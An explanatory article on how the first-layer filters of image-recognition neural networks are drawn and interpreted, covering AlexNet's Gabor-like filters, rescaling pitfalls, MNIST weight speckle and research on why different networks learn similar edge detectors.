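# Visualising the first layer of neural networks, and why the rest is hard to understand

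## What is the first layer of a neural network, and what would it mean to understand the rest?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, for example the pixels of a photograph into a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Programmers write the arithmetic but leave most of the numbers blank, and a training procedure fills in these numbers, called weights or parameters, from examples. Nearly everything a network can do depends on its weights. A toy network has a few thousand of them, and the largest language models have trillions.

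A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, the second takes the first layer's results, and so on up to the output. In a network that recognises images, anyone can draw the first layer's weights as small pictures, in which most people see edges and patches of colour. This does not work for deeper layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and they spend most of their effort on those deeper layers.

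### Neurons, filters and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more learned number (the bias) and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function *f*:

activation = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The weighted sum is a dot product, and the lecture notes in TU Delft's *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) define a neuron in these terms. A common choice for *f* is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without such a function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

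The simplest kind of layer connects every neuron to every input. In a Stanford lecture, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) use the example of a colour image 32 pixels on a side. It holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a value for each of the three colour channels (red, green and blue). A layer of 100 neurons that takes all these numbers as one long list needs 307,200 weights. The lecturers object that flattening the image into a list destroys its spatial structure, because nothing in the list marks which pixels were neighbours.

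A convolutional layer keeps the neighbours together. Each of its neurons has a small grid of weights, the filter or kernel, and the layer slides that grid over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Lecture slides from MIT work through a case small enough to check by hand. The "image" is a single row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, and the filter has three weights, −1 1 −1. At the far left the filter covers the pixels 0 0 1, and the sum comes to −1. The eight possible positions give

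−1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0

and after ReLU only the 1 in sixth place remains. There the filter sat on a bright pixel with a dark pixel on either side. So these three weights make a detector for isolated bright dots, and a reader could have worked that out from the weights alone, without running anything. (Strictly speaking this operation is correlation, since true convolution flips the filter first. The field calls it convolution anyway.)

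Photographs add a second dimension and colour. The University of Leeds' *Convolutional neural networks* explains that the layer applies a separate grid of weights to each colour channel, adds the three results at every position and then adds the bias. Each filter produces one map of activations across the image, so a layer with 96 filters produces a stack of 96 maps. Course notes from Stanford University describe the whole network as a series of layers that each turn one block of numbers into another. The first block is the image itself, which is three channels deep.

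Training sets the weights. They usually start as random numbers. The training program runs the network on examples, and a loss function measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers. For every weight, the program then works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

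Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the loss rises by 0.2 per unit of increase in some weight, and the learning rate is 0.01, the program lowers the weight by 0.002. It repeats this many times for every weight in the network. Nobody decides whether a particular filter should detect dots, edges, or anything else.

### The size and shape of AlexNet's first layer

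The usual example of a first layer comes from AlexNet, an image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes, and it did considerably better than earlier systems. It has five convolutional layers and about 60 million parameters. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, 11 pixels high and 3 colour channels deep:

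- 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights in each filter
- 363 × 96 = 34,848 weights in the layer
- 34,848 ÷ 60,000,000 ≈ 0.06% of the network

Someone who looked at one weight per second would get through AlexNet's first layer in under ten hours. The rest of the network would take almost two years, and a language model with a trillion weights would take about 32,000 years.

The first layer is special because its weights multiply the pixels directly. Each filter therefore has the same shape as an 11-by-11 patch of image, with a red, a green and a blue number at each point. Rescaling those numbers to the range of a screen turns the filter into a tiny colour picture. All 96 filters together come to 11,616 pixels, about as many as an icon 108 pixels square. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say these weights are easy to understand as images because they connect directly to the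 colour channels.

The picture also tells a viewer something about what the neuron does. Guerzhoy (2016), in *Understanding How ConvNets See*, puts the rule simply: the neuron's activation is highest when the input looks like its weights. This follows from the geometry of the dot product. If w is the filter and x is a patch of image, both written as lists of 363 numbers, then

w · x = |w| |x| cos θ

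where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors and θ is the angle between them. Among patches of equal length, the sum is largest when θ is zero, which means that the patch is a scaled copy of the filter. (The condition on length matters, because a patch with more contrast can produce a bigger sum while matching the filter less well.) So a picture of a first-layer filter doubles as a picture of the patch that excites it most.

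The second layer has no such link to the image. Its weights multiply first-layer activations, and an activation has no colour.

### Transformers

Most language models use a different design, the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A learned table, the embedding, maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers). That vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text that every later layer reads from and adds to. These layers alternate between attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. An MLP layer then processes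 each position separately. It contains the transformer's neurons, which are again weighted sums followed by a nonlinear function. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into a score for every token that could come next. Gradient descent sets all the weights, as it does in AlexNet.

### Three meanings of "understanding a network"

People who say they understand a neural network, or that nobody does, may mean quite different things by "understand". Much of the confusion on this subject comes from mixing up these meanings.

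Understanding a neural network can mean knowing how it came about: its architecture, loss function, training data and the rule that updates its weights. A network's makers know all of this, even if they keep it secret. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students on deep learning courses come to understand such code well. But the code is the same before and after training, because what the network learns is stored in its weights.

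Another meaning is being able to predict what the network will do. Testing gives some of this ability, but how much is hard to tell from the tests. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a set of lecture slides from Boston University, illustrates this with a program that judges whether a film review is positive. It correctly answers "positive" for "The movie was great" and "negative" for "I hated it", so a tester might conclude that it understands what reviewers mean. But the program is just a list of seven rules. If the text contains "great", "good" or "love", the answer is positive; if it contains "bad", "worst" or "hate", the answer is negative; in every other case, the answer is positive. The program would therefore label "It was dreadful" as positive. Reading the rules reveals this error, which tests would miss if every review contained one of the keywords.

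Real networks also sometimes reach the right answer in the wrong way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, collects several examples. Image classifiers tend to recognise elephants by the texture of their skin more than by their shape, and some identify fish partly by the fingers of the person holding them. Someone who tested such a fish classifier only on photos of people holding their catch would see excellent results and have little warning that it might fail on a fish in the sea.

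Explanation, in the sense that matters for mechanistic interpretability, means saying which learned computation produces the behaviour. We can lack this even when we can predict the behaviour perfectly. For example, anyone who can do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2) can predict the answers of a network that has mastered it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned this task. A person might add the numbers and carry, but the transformer used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents quantities as combinations of waves. The method surprised researchers, who understood it only in retrospect.

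Under the definition Sharkey and colleagues adopt, people understand a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. Mueller's review classifier easily meets this standard, because a person who has read its seven rules can work out its answer to any sentence. Lillicrap and Kording have a more demanding standard. They imagine a language for describing trained networks that would let a programmer write a powerful image recogniser directly, with no training, though in 2019 they knew of no such language.

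According to Sharkey and colleagues, explaining a neural network requires breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing that hypothesis. These steps look easy in AlexNet's first layer. The filters are a natural set of parts. A picture of a filter suggests a hypothesis, such as that the filter responds to vertical edges, and a researcher can test this by feeding it edges at various angles and recording the activations. Every step is harder deeper in a network, including the choice of parts, because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things.

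A researcher who has the model can read every weight, record every activation and repeat any experiment, so none of the difficulty comes from missing data. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access. As Voss and colleagues point out, even a complete map of which neurons in a brain connect to which would not show whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. They compare a trained network to a large computer program that survives only in compiled form, as raw machine instructions without the names and comments its programmers wrote. Researchers can read every instruction but have to work out what the values stand for. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a compiled program, unlike a trained network, once had an author who knew what each variable meant.

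Lillicrap and Kording granted in 2019 that the weights and elementary operations completely describe a network, but said that neither they nor anyone they knew could explain how one tells a cat from a dog. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote of later large language models on its interpretability research website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For a long time, the main aim of its interpretability team was to find out by breaking models down completely into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Smith and six colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

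Not everyone agrees that trained networks are this hard to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters.

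## How is a picture of the first layer made, and what does it show?

That disagreement is mostly about deeper layers. Drawing the first layer takes only a few lines of code, and the only real choice is how to turn weights into colours. This choice determines which properties of a filter are visible in the picture.

### Drawing the filters

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and filter. AlexNet's first-layer array measures 11 × 11 × 3 × 96. A drawing program works through it like this:

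1. Take one filter out of the array and treat it as a small colour image.
2. Rescale the numbers. Weights are mostly small positive and negative fractions, while a screen expects values from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). The usual formula is pixel = 255 × (w − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the smallest and largest weights in some chosen group.
3. Enlarge every weight into a plain square. (Smooth enlargement also works, but it makes filters look smoother than they are.)
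4. Do the same for the other filters and tile the results, for example in 8 rows of 12.

sklearn-theano's *Visualization of first layer filters* contains a short Python script of this kind for OverFeat, an image classifier similar to AlexNet. Some software stores the colour channels in the order blue, green, red, and a program that forgets to swap them will draw red filters in blue.

The script rescales each colour channel of each filter using that channel's own minimum and maximum, so every channel runs from fully dark to fully bright. This discards the absolute size of the weights. A filter with weights between −0.001 and 0.001 looks just as crisp as one with weights between −0.3 and 0.3, though the larger weights have 300 times the effect.

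Scaling the weights to shades of grey also hides their signs. A weight of zero becomes 64, a dark grey, if the weights run from −0.1 to 0.3, but 191, a light grey, if they run from −0.3 to 0.1. A viewer therefore can't tell from the shade alone whether a bright pixel at that position would raise or lower the neuron's total.

Stretching each channel separately also distorts colour. Suppose a filter has the same edge pattern in all three channels, but the red weights are 30 times as large as the others. In practice, this filter detects red edges. After stretching, all three channels look identical, so the picture is grey.

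Other choices of range lose less information. Using one range per filter keeps the balance between its colours, while using one for the whole layer lets a viewer compare filters, though weak ones are barely visible. scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* uses a layer-wide range with limits at half the most extreme weights, so weights beyond those limits appear pure black or pure white. A range from −m to m, where m is the largest absolute weight, also shows each weight's sign, because zero is always mid-grey.

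### What AlexNet and InceptionV1 have in their first layers

Most of AlexNet's 96 pictures show stripes or edges at various angles and widths, and the rest are soft blobs of colour. The striped ones resemble Gabor filters, patterns of parallel stripes that fade out from the centre.

The 96 filters also fall into two halves. AlexNet was too big for the 3 GB of memory on one of its graphics processors (GPUs), so Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split it across two, with 48 first-layer filters on each. Filters in the second layer received input only from the first-layer maps on their own GPU. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the filters on one GPU became largely insensitive to colour and those on the other largely colour-specific. This happened on every run, whatever the random starting weights, although which GPU had the colour filters could change.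 The three researchers attributed the split to the restricted connections. The separation in AlexNet's picture is therefore partly a result of limited GPU memory in 2012, and we shouldn't expect it in a network that runs on a single GPU.

InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, has 64 first-layer filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. Most of them are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one colour beside a roughly complementary one, such as blue next to yellow. InceptionV1's filters look messier than those of other networks, probably because the training signal reached the early layers only weakly.

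In both networks, most striped filters have a partner with light and dark swapped, like a photographic negative. The arithmetic of a very small filter helps explain why a network would use two filters for one pattern.

### An edge filter worked by hand

Take a 3 × 3 filter for a single-channel image, with a bias of zero:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. On a flat grey patch, where every pixel is 0.5, the left column contributes 3 × (−1) × 0.5 = −1.5 and the right column contributes 1.5. The sum is zero, as it is for any other even shade. If the patch is black except for a white right-hand column, the sum is 3. If the white column is on the left instead, the sum is −3, which ReLU replaces with zero.

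The table adds a faint edge and the results for the negative filter, which has 1 on the left and −1 on the right.

| Patch (all three rows alike) | Sum | After ReLU | Negative filter, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark to bright: 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Faint dark to bright: 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bright to dark: 1, 0, 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

A horizontal edge gives zero as well, because the left and right pixels of each row match and cancel.

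After ReLU, the filter gives the same output for a bright-to-dark edge as for a blank wall. If the layer had only this filter, later layers could not tell the two apart. Adding the negative filter solves the problem, and together the two outputs preserve the original sum *s* exactly:

*s* = ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(−*s*)

The next layer can also add the two outputs to detect an edge of either kind.

The negative filter also detects lines at positions the original filter misses. For example, a line detector with −1, 2, −1 in each of its three rows gives 6 when a white line one pixel wide runs down the middle column. If the line shifts one pixel sideways, the sum drops to −3, so the filter outputs 0 and its negative outputs 3.

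Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, measured how common such pairs are. They scaled all of AlexNet's filters to length one and, for each filter, found the other filter in the layer whose dot product with it was lowest. At that length, a dot product of −1 means the two filters are exact opposites, and 0 means they are unrelated.

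The lowest of 95 values will be negative even if the filters are pure noise. With 363 random weights per filter, it would typically be about −0.13. Shang and colleagues therefore ran the same search on random filters, whose values clustered just below zero. AlexNet's first-layer values were clearly more negative. The difference shrank layer by layer, so pairing occurs mainly in the early layers.

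They suspected that ReLU was the reason for the pairs, and tested this by modifying the network so that every filter outputs both ReLU(*s*) and ReLU(−*s*). A filter's negative version is then redundant, so the pairs should disappear, and they did. The modified networks also needed fewer filters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a modified network with half as many filters and 0.7 million parameters instead of 1.4 million made errors on 9.4% of test images, compared with 10.2% for the original. Many of the original filters were therefore duplicates that the network needed only because ReLU discards negative sums.

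*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar case, in which an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had two filters for edges at 135 degrees, one going from dark to bright and the other from bright to dark. A first layer built from specially designed edge-detecting neurons had only one copy of each shape, and the space this freed went to other shapes, such as corners and thin lines.

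### The Gabor function

"Gabor filter" also has an exact meaning. The Gabor function, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor, is a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Here x and y are distances in pixels from the centre of the pattern. The other letters are settings:

- θ, the orientation, rotates the pattern. At θ = 0 the stripes are vertical.
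- f, the frequency, is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. At f = 0.2 the stripes repeat every five pixels.
- σ, the width, controls how fast the stripes fade. At a distance of 2σ from the centre, their contrast is down to about 14%.
- φ, the phase, shifts the stripes sideways under the bell curve. At φ = 0 a bright stripe sits in the middle with a dark one on either side, which makes a line detector. At φ = π/2 one side is bright and the other dark, which makes an edge detector.
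- A, the amplitude, is the overall strength, which the usual rescaling throws away.

Adding π to the phase moves the stripes by half a cycle and flips the sign of every value. So the two filters in a negative pair are the same Gabor function with phases half a cycle apart. At f = 0 and φ = 0, the function has no stripes and is a round blob. The formula doesn't include colour, so a colour filter needs a separate fit for each channel.

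Engineers also design Gabor filters by hand. *GaborNet* (2019) starts its first layer from a standard set whose stripes repeat every 4 pixels, then every 5.7, 8, 11.3 and so on, with each spacing √2 times the one before.

In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) tested how closely learned filters match the formula. They trained a network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and examined a layer of 64 filters, each with 7 × 7 weights. They used a standard curve-fitting routine to search for the settings that brought the formula closest to each filter. For the 48 best matches, the average correlation between the filter and its fitted formula was 92.61%. Squaring that figure suggests that the formula accounts for roughly 86% of the variation in those filters' weights.

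This is a good fit, but the average overstates it a little because it leaves out the worst-fitting quarter of the filters. Bertoni and colleagues report that some filters had more complex shapes, neither stripes nor blobs. The 48 filters were spread fairly evenly across orientations, and most had narrow stripes. The researchers had also put an extra single-filter layer in front, modelled on a relay station between the eye and the brain's visual cortex. Without it, blobs appeared among the striped filters.

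Another way to test the description is to build networks whose filters have to fit it. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports on networks whose Gabor layers could learn only the settings of Gabor functions, not free weights. These networks came close to the accuracy of standard networks on several datasets and sometimes beat it. An AlexNet built this way learned blobs, edges and bars much like those of the original. So these networks worked nearly as well without whatever the formula misses about early filters.

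### Frequency response

We can also examine a filter by using the formula to work out how strongly it responds to stripes of every width and angle. This is the filter's frequency response, which a program can compute from the weights with a Fourier transform.

For the 3 × 3 edge filter above, pen and paper will do. Its greatest response to vertical stripes with *f* cycles per pixel, and brightness varying by 1 either side of the average, is

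6 · |sin(2πf)|

At f = 0 the patch is flat and the response is zero. The response peaks at 6 when f = 1/4, where the stripes repeat every four pixels. It is zero again at f = 1/2, where dark and bright columns alternate, so the left and right columns under the filter are the same and cancel. Engineers call this an oriented band-pass filter because it lets through a middle band of frequencies at one orientation.

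A Gabor filter's response, plotted against frequency, is a bell-shaped bump centred on the filter's frequency *f*, with a width of 1/(2πσ). For a filter with σ = 2 pixels, the bump is about 0.08 cycles per pixel wide. Smaller filters have wider bumps, so a filter only a few pixels across responds to a fairly wide range of frequencies.

*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) reports fitting an oriented band-pass function to every convolutional filter in AlexNet by adjusting the function's centre frequency and width. The median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in all the later ones. AlexNet's last three convolutional layers use 3 × 3 grids, and a function with a few free settings will usually fit nine numbers more easily than the 121 in a first-layer 11 × 11 grid, so I would not take the lower error as a sign that deeper filters are more Gabor-like.

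### Activation maps and the patches that excite a filter most

Weights show what a filter would respond to, but a researcher can also run the network on a particular photograph and draw the activations to see what the filter responds to there. AlexNet moves each filter four pixels at a time, which gives a map of 55 × 55 activations per filter. In greyscale, the map of a vertical-edge filter looks like a sketch of the photograph with only the upright outlines. A blog post, *visualizing features from a convolutional neural network*, shows a simpler case, a first-layer filter whose activations are high wherever the image is green.

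In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski and colleagues describe a tool they built that draws activation maps live from a webcam, so a user can move an object and watch the maps change. Activation maps can also be drawn for deeper layers. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia show them for AlexNet's fifth layer, where each map is only 13 by 13 pixels.

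A researcher can also run many photographs through the network and keep the patches that activate a filter most strongly. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) represents each neuron by its single best patch from ImageNet's validation photographs. The best patches for a first-layer filter look like the filter itself, as expected from the dot product. The online guide ml4a describes a filter with a diagonal pattern whose top patches all have strong diagonal slopes, and another whose top patches are dark green squares.

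However, the best patch is an extreme case, chosen from about 151 million patches (50,000 photographs with 55 × 55 positions in each). It will tend to have very high contrast, and it does not show how the filter responds to an ordinary piece of sky or carpet.

### Why 3 × 3 filters show so little

Many later networks, including the classifier VGG-16, have first-layer filters of only 3 × 3 pixels. A picture of such a filter is nine coloured squares. One light-dark cycle takes at least two pixels, so the filter can fit at most one and a half cycles, which leaves no room for stripes to fade. *Gabor filter incorporated CNN for compression* (2021) enlarged the first-layer filters of VGG-16 and a smaller network, ResNet-20, from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 when fitting Gabor functions to them.

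A small filter can still detect a recognisable pattern, as the one in the hand-worked example does. But networks like VGG-16 detect larger patterns by stacking layers. Two consecutive 3 × 3 layers cover a 5 × 5 patch of the image, and three cover 7 × 7. AlexNet can store a broad set of stripes in one filter, but these networks spread it over the weights of several layers, so no single filter contains a picture of it.

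Light training can make a picture of the first layer even harder to interpret. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a small network trained on colour photographs of fast food. After training, 95.8% of its first-layer weights were still inside the range from which the software had drawn their random starting values. Weights can change without leaving that range, but a picture of this layer may well reflect the random starting values more than the photographs.

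### Speckle in networks that read digits

Random starting weights also explain the speckle seen in first-layer pictures from networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each image is 28 pixels square, and every neuron in a fully connected first layer has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, so its weights can be shown as a 28 × 28 picture. The middle often shows smudges and bits of stroke, while the border shows fine speckle, like television static. A viewer could easily mistake this speckle for something the network has learned about corners.

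The corners of the MNIST images are blank. According to *The MNIST Database*, each digit's centre of mass is in the middle of the image. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images.

For a single image, the gradient of a first-layer weight is

∂L/∂wᵢ = δ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the pixel the weight multiplies and δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's total. If xᵢ is zero in every image, the gradient is zero at every step, and the weight stays at its random starting value. The scikit-learn example has 40 neurons in its first layer, so 65 × 40 = 2,600 of its weights never receive a gradient from the data.

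In a PyTorch forum thread, *Zero gradient in firt layer*, a user asked why the first layer of a network trained on images of digits had zero gradients. The code was correct. Another participant drew one neuron's gradient as a 28 × 28 image and suggested that the zeros came from the blank borders of the digit images.

The speckle does no harm on MNIST, because the network multiplies those weights by zero. It could matter for an image with a stray mark in the corner, because the mark would add a random amount to every neuron's total.

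Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, gradually fades the speckle to an even grey. Many programs shift and rescale MNIST's pixels before training, so that blank ones have a value of about −0.42 instead of zero. The weights at those pixels then receive gradients, but the gradient is the same for all of one neuron's weights there, so they move up or down together. The differences between them, which appear as speckle, remain.

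Random starting weights can also put false colour into a picture. If a network is trained on greyscale images stored as three identical colour channels, the red, green and blue weights at each position receive identical gradients. Any difference between them is left over from their starting values, and it can make the filters look colourful.

The size of the starting weights affects how much of this noise is visible. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) describes a network that learned to reproduce MNIST digits and had 256 neurons in its first layer. The pictures of its baseline version looked like noise with a common choice of starting weights, but showed faint outlines of digits when the starting weights were about 36 times smaller.

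## Why do different networks learn such similar first layers?

AlexNet and InceptionV1 came from different teams and have different designs, yet the first-layer filters in both are mostly stripes and colour contrasts. The same is true of many other image networks. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), first-layer filters often become edge and blob detectors whatever task the network is trained on.

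Most experiments on convolutional networks suggest that they learn edge filters because of the statistics of images, rather than because recognising objects requires them. Vision scientists explained similar patterns in the brain this way decades before AlexNet, arguing that edges are an efficient way to describe natural scenes, whatever the description is used for. The experiments explain some properties of the filters much better than others.

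### Edge detectors in the visual cortex

Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found a type they called simple cells. A simple cell roughly adds up the light falling on a small part of the visual field, counting some places positively and others negatively, much as a first-layer filter does with pixels. This pattern of positive and negative places is the cell's receptive field. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* describes many of these fields as localised (confined to a small area), oriented and band-pass. Gabor functions fit the oriented ones well.

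The neuroscientist Horace Barlow asked why we have edge detectors, and proposed that early vision removes redundancy. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so a list of pixel values mostly repeats itself. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* describes a related hypothesis of Barlow's, that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few of them active as possible.

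The simplest tool for removing redundancy is principal component analysis (PCA). Given many image patches, it finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction, or principal component, has the shape of a patch, so it can serve as a filter. For photographs, the first components are broad changes in brightness, and the later ones are increasingly fine stripes and checks. The outputs of these filters are uncorrelated.

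But when Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, looked at the principal components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes, they did not get a full set of filters like those of simple cells in the cortex. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* identifies the main failure, which is that PCA filters spread over the whole patch, while simple cells respond to a small area. The filters spread out because PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. In photographs, those correlations depend mainly on the distance between the pixels and hardly at all on their position, so they don't favour a stripe in one place over another.

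### Sparse codes and independent components

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, also from 1996, Olshausen and Field tried a different objective. They described each patch I as a sum of basis functions, which are small pictures w₁, w₂ and so on, each multiplied by a coefficient h:

I(x, y) ≈ h₁w₁(x, y) + h₂w₂(x, y) + … 

The basis functions are the same for every patch, while the coefficients change from patch to patch. A learning program adjusts both to make this cost small:

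cost = (squared error of the reconstruction) + c · (|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. This penalty favours sparse codes, in which most coefficients are near zero and a few are large. For example, the coefficients 1, 0, 0, 0 and ½, ½, ½, ½ have the same sum of squares, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 2, so the penalty for the sparse set is half as large. Other penalties also work.

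Short edges are common in photographs. If one basis function looks like a short edge, a single large coefficient can describe a patch that contains that edge. Describing the same edge with waves that cross the whole patch would require combining many of them. After training on natural images, the basis functions were localised, oriented and band-pass, like the receptive fields of simple cells.

Bell and Sejnowski (1996) started from another criterion, independence. They trained a set of filters to pass on as much information about the image as possible, which makes the outputs as independent as possible. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although anyone who knows x also knows x². PCA removes only correlation, while independent component analysis (ICA) also tries to remove dependence of this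 sort. Some of the resulting filters were Gabor-like and resembled those of Olshausen and Field. Their outputs on natural scenes were also sparser than the outputs of PCA filters or whitening filters. (Whitening rescales an input so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.)

Neither program received labels for what was in the photographs, so the statistics of natural scenes are enough to produce edge filters, given a suitable objective, even without a task.

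The match with the brain is only partial. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites work by Ringach, who found important differences between simple cells in macaques and ICA filters. Evidence on whether the cortex uses sparse codes is also mixed. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* cites reports of sparse activity, dense activity and mixtures of both.

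The results on natural scenes do not explain why training AlexNet with gradient descent also produces edge filters, because its loss function is based on predicting the correct labels and has no term for sparsity or independence.

### The energy profile

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, began by measuring how similar first layers really are. This is harder than it sounds. Two networks may learn the same filters in a different order, or may have different numbers of them, so comparing filter 1 with filter 1 is no use. Chowers and Weiss compared whole layers, using what they call the energy profile:

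eᵢ² = (1/K) · [(w₁ · uᵢ)² + (w₂ · uᵢ)² + … + (w_K · uᵢ)²]

Here w₁ to w_K are the K filters in the layer and uᵢ is the i-th principal component of the training patches. If a layer has two filters whose dot products with a component are 0.6 and −0.8, the energy for that component is √((0.36 + 0.64)/2), or about 0.71. Reordering the filters doesn't change the energy, and neither does swapping light and dark in one of them, because squaring removes the sign.

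A 3 × 3 colour filter has 27 weights, so the image patches it covers have 27 principal components and the profile has 27 numbers. The components of photographs run roughly from coarse patterns to fine ones, so the profile is something like a frequency response for the whole layer.

Chowers and Weiss trained versions of VGG11, which is similar to VGG-16 but smaller, and compared their profiles with each other and with those of ResNet18, which has a different design. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The table gives the correlations between profiles.

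| Dataset | Different random seeds | Different numbers of filters | VGG11 and ResNet18 | Trained and untrained VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.18 |

Before training, the profile is nearly flat, because a layer with random weights responds about equally to every component. After training, it has a hump, with the strongest response at intermediate frequencies and only weak responses to the coarsest and finest patterns. The near-zero correlations in the last column show that the hump comes from training, but they are otherwise less informative than they look, because a flat profile has almost no shape to correlate with.

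### Does the task need these filters?

There is a good argument that a classifier should favour intermediate frequencies, because the finest detail in a photograph is often noise and the broadest changes in brightness often come from the lighting. Human vision is also most sensitive to the middle of the range. On this view, different networks learn similar first layers because that kind of layer is best for recognising objects.

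If that were right, a network with a bad first layer should do worse. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10, either normally or with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. In the deeper networks, freezing barely changed the loss or accuracy on either training or validation images. The later layers evidently learned to work with random filters.

They also trained networks on random labels, so one picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". A large network can memorise such labels, but ignoring the lighting doesn't help it do so, because the labels are unrelated to the objects. If the hump exists to help with recognition, it should disappear in these networks. But the profiles of networks trained on true and random labels had correlations of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA.

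So networks learn the usual first layer even when there are no real categories to learn, and a deep VGG can learn real categories without it. Many first layers allow an equally low loss, but gradient descent keeps arriving at one kind. Chowers and Weiss point out that there would be no reason to expect the same profile if someone trained these networks with a different search over the weights, such as an evolutionary algorithm.

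The frozen-layer result is clearest for deep networks; freezing the first layer made a more visible difference in shallower ones. The small filters probably help explain the result too. VGG11 has 64 first-layer filters, each applied to a patch of only 27 numbers. Even if the weights are random, the patch can almost always be recovered exactly from the 64 weighted sums before ReLU, so a good first layer may add little.

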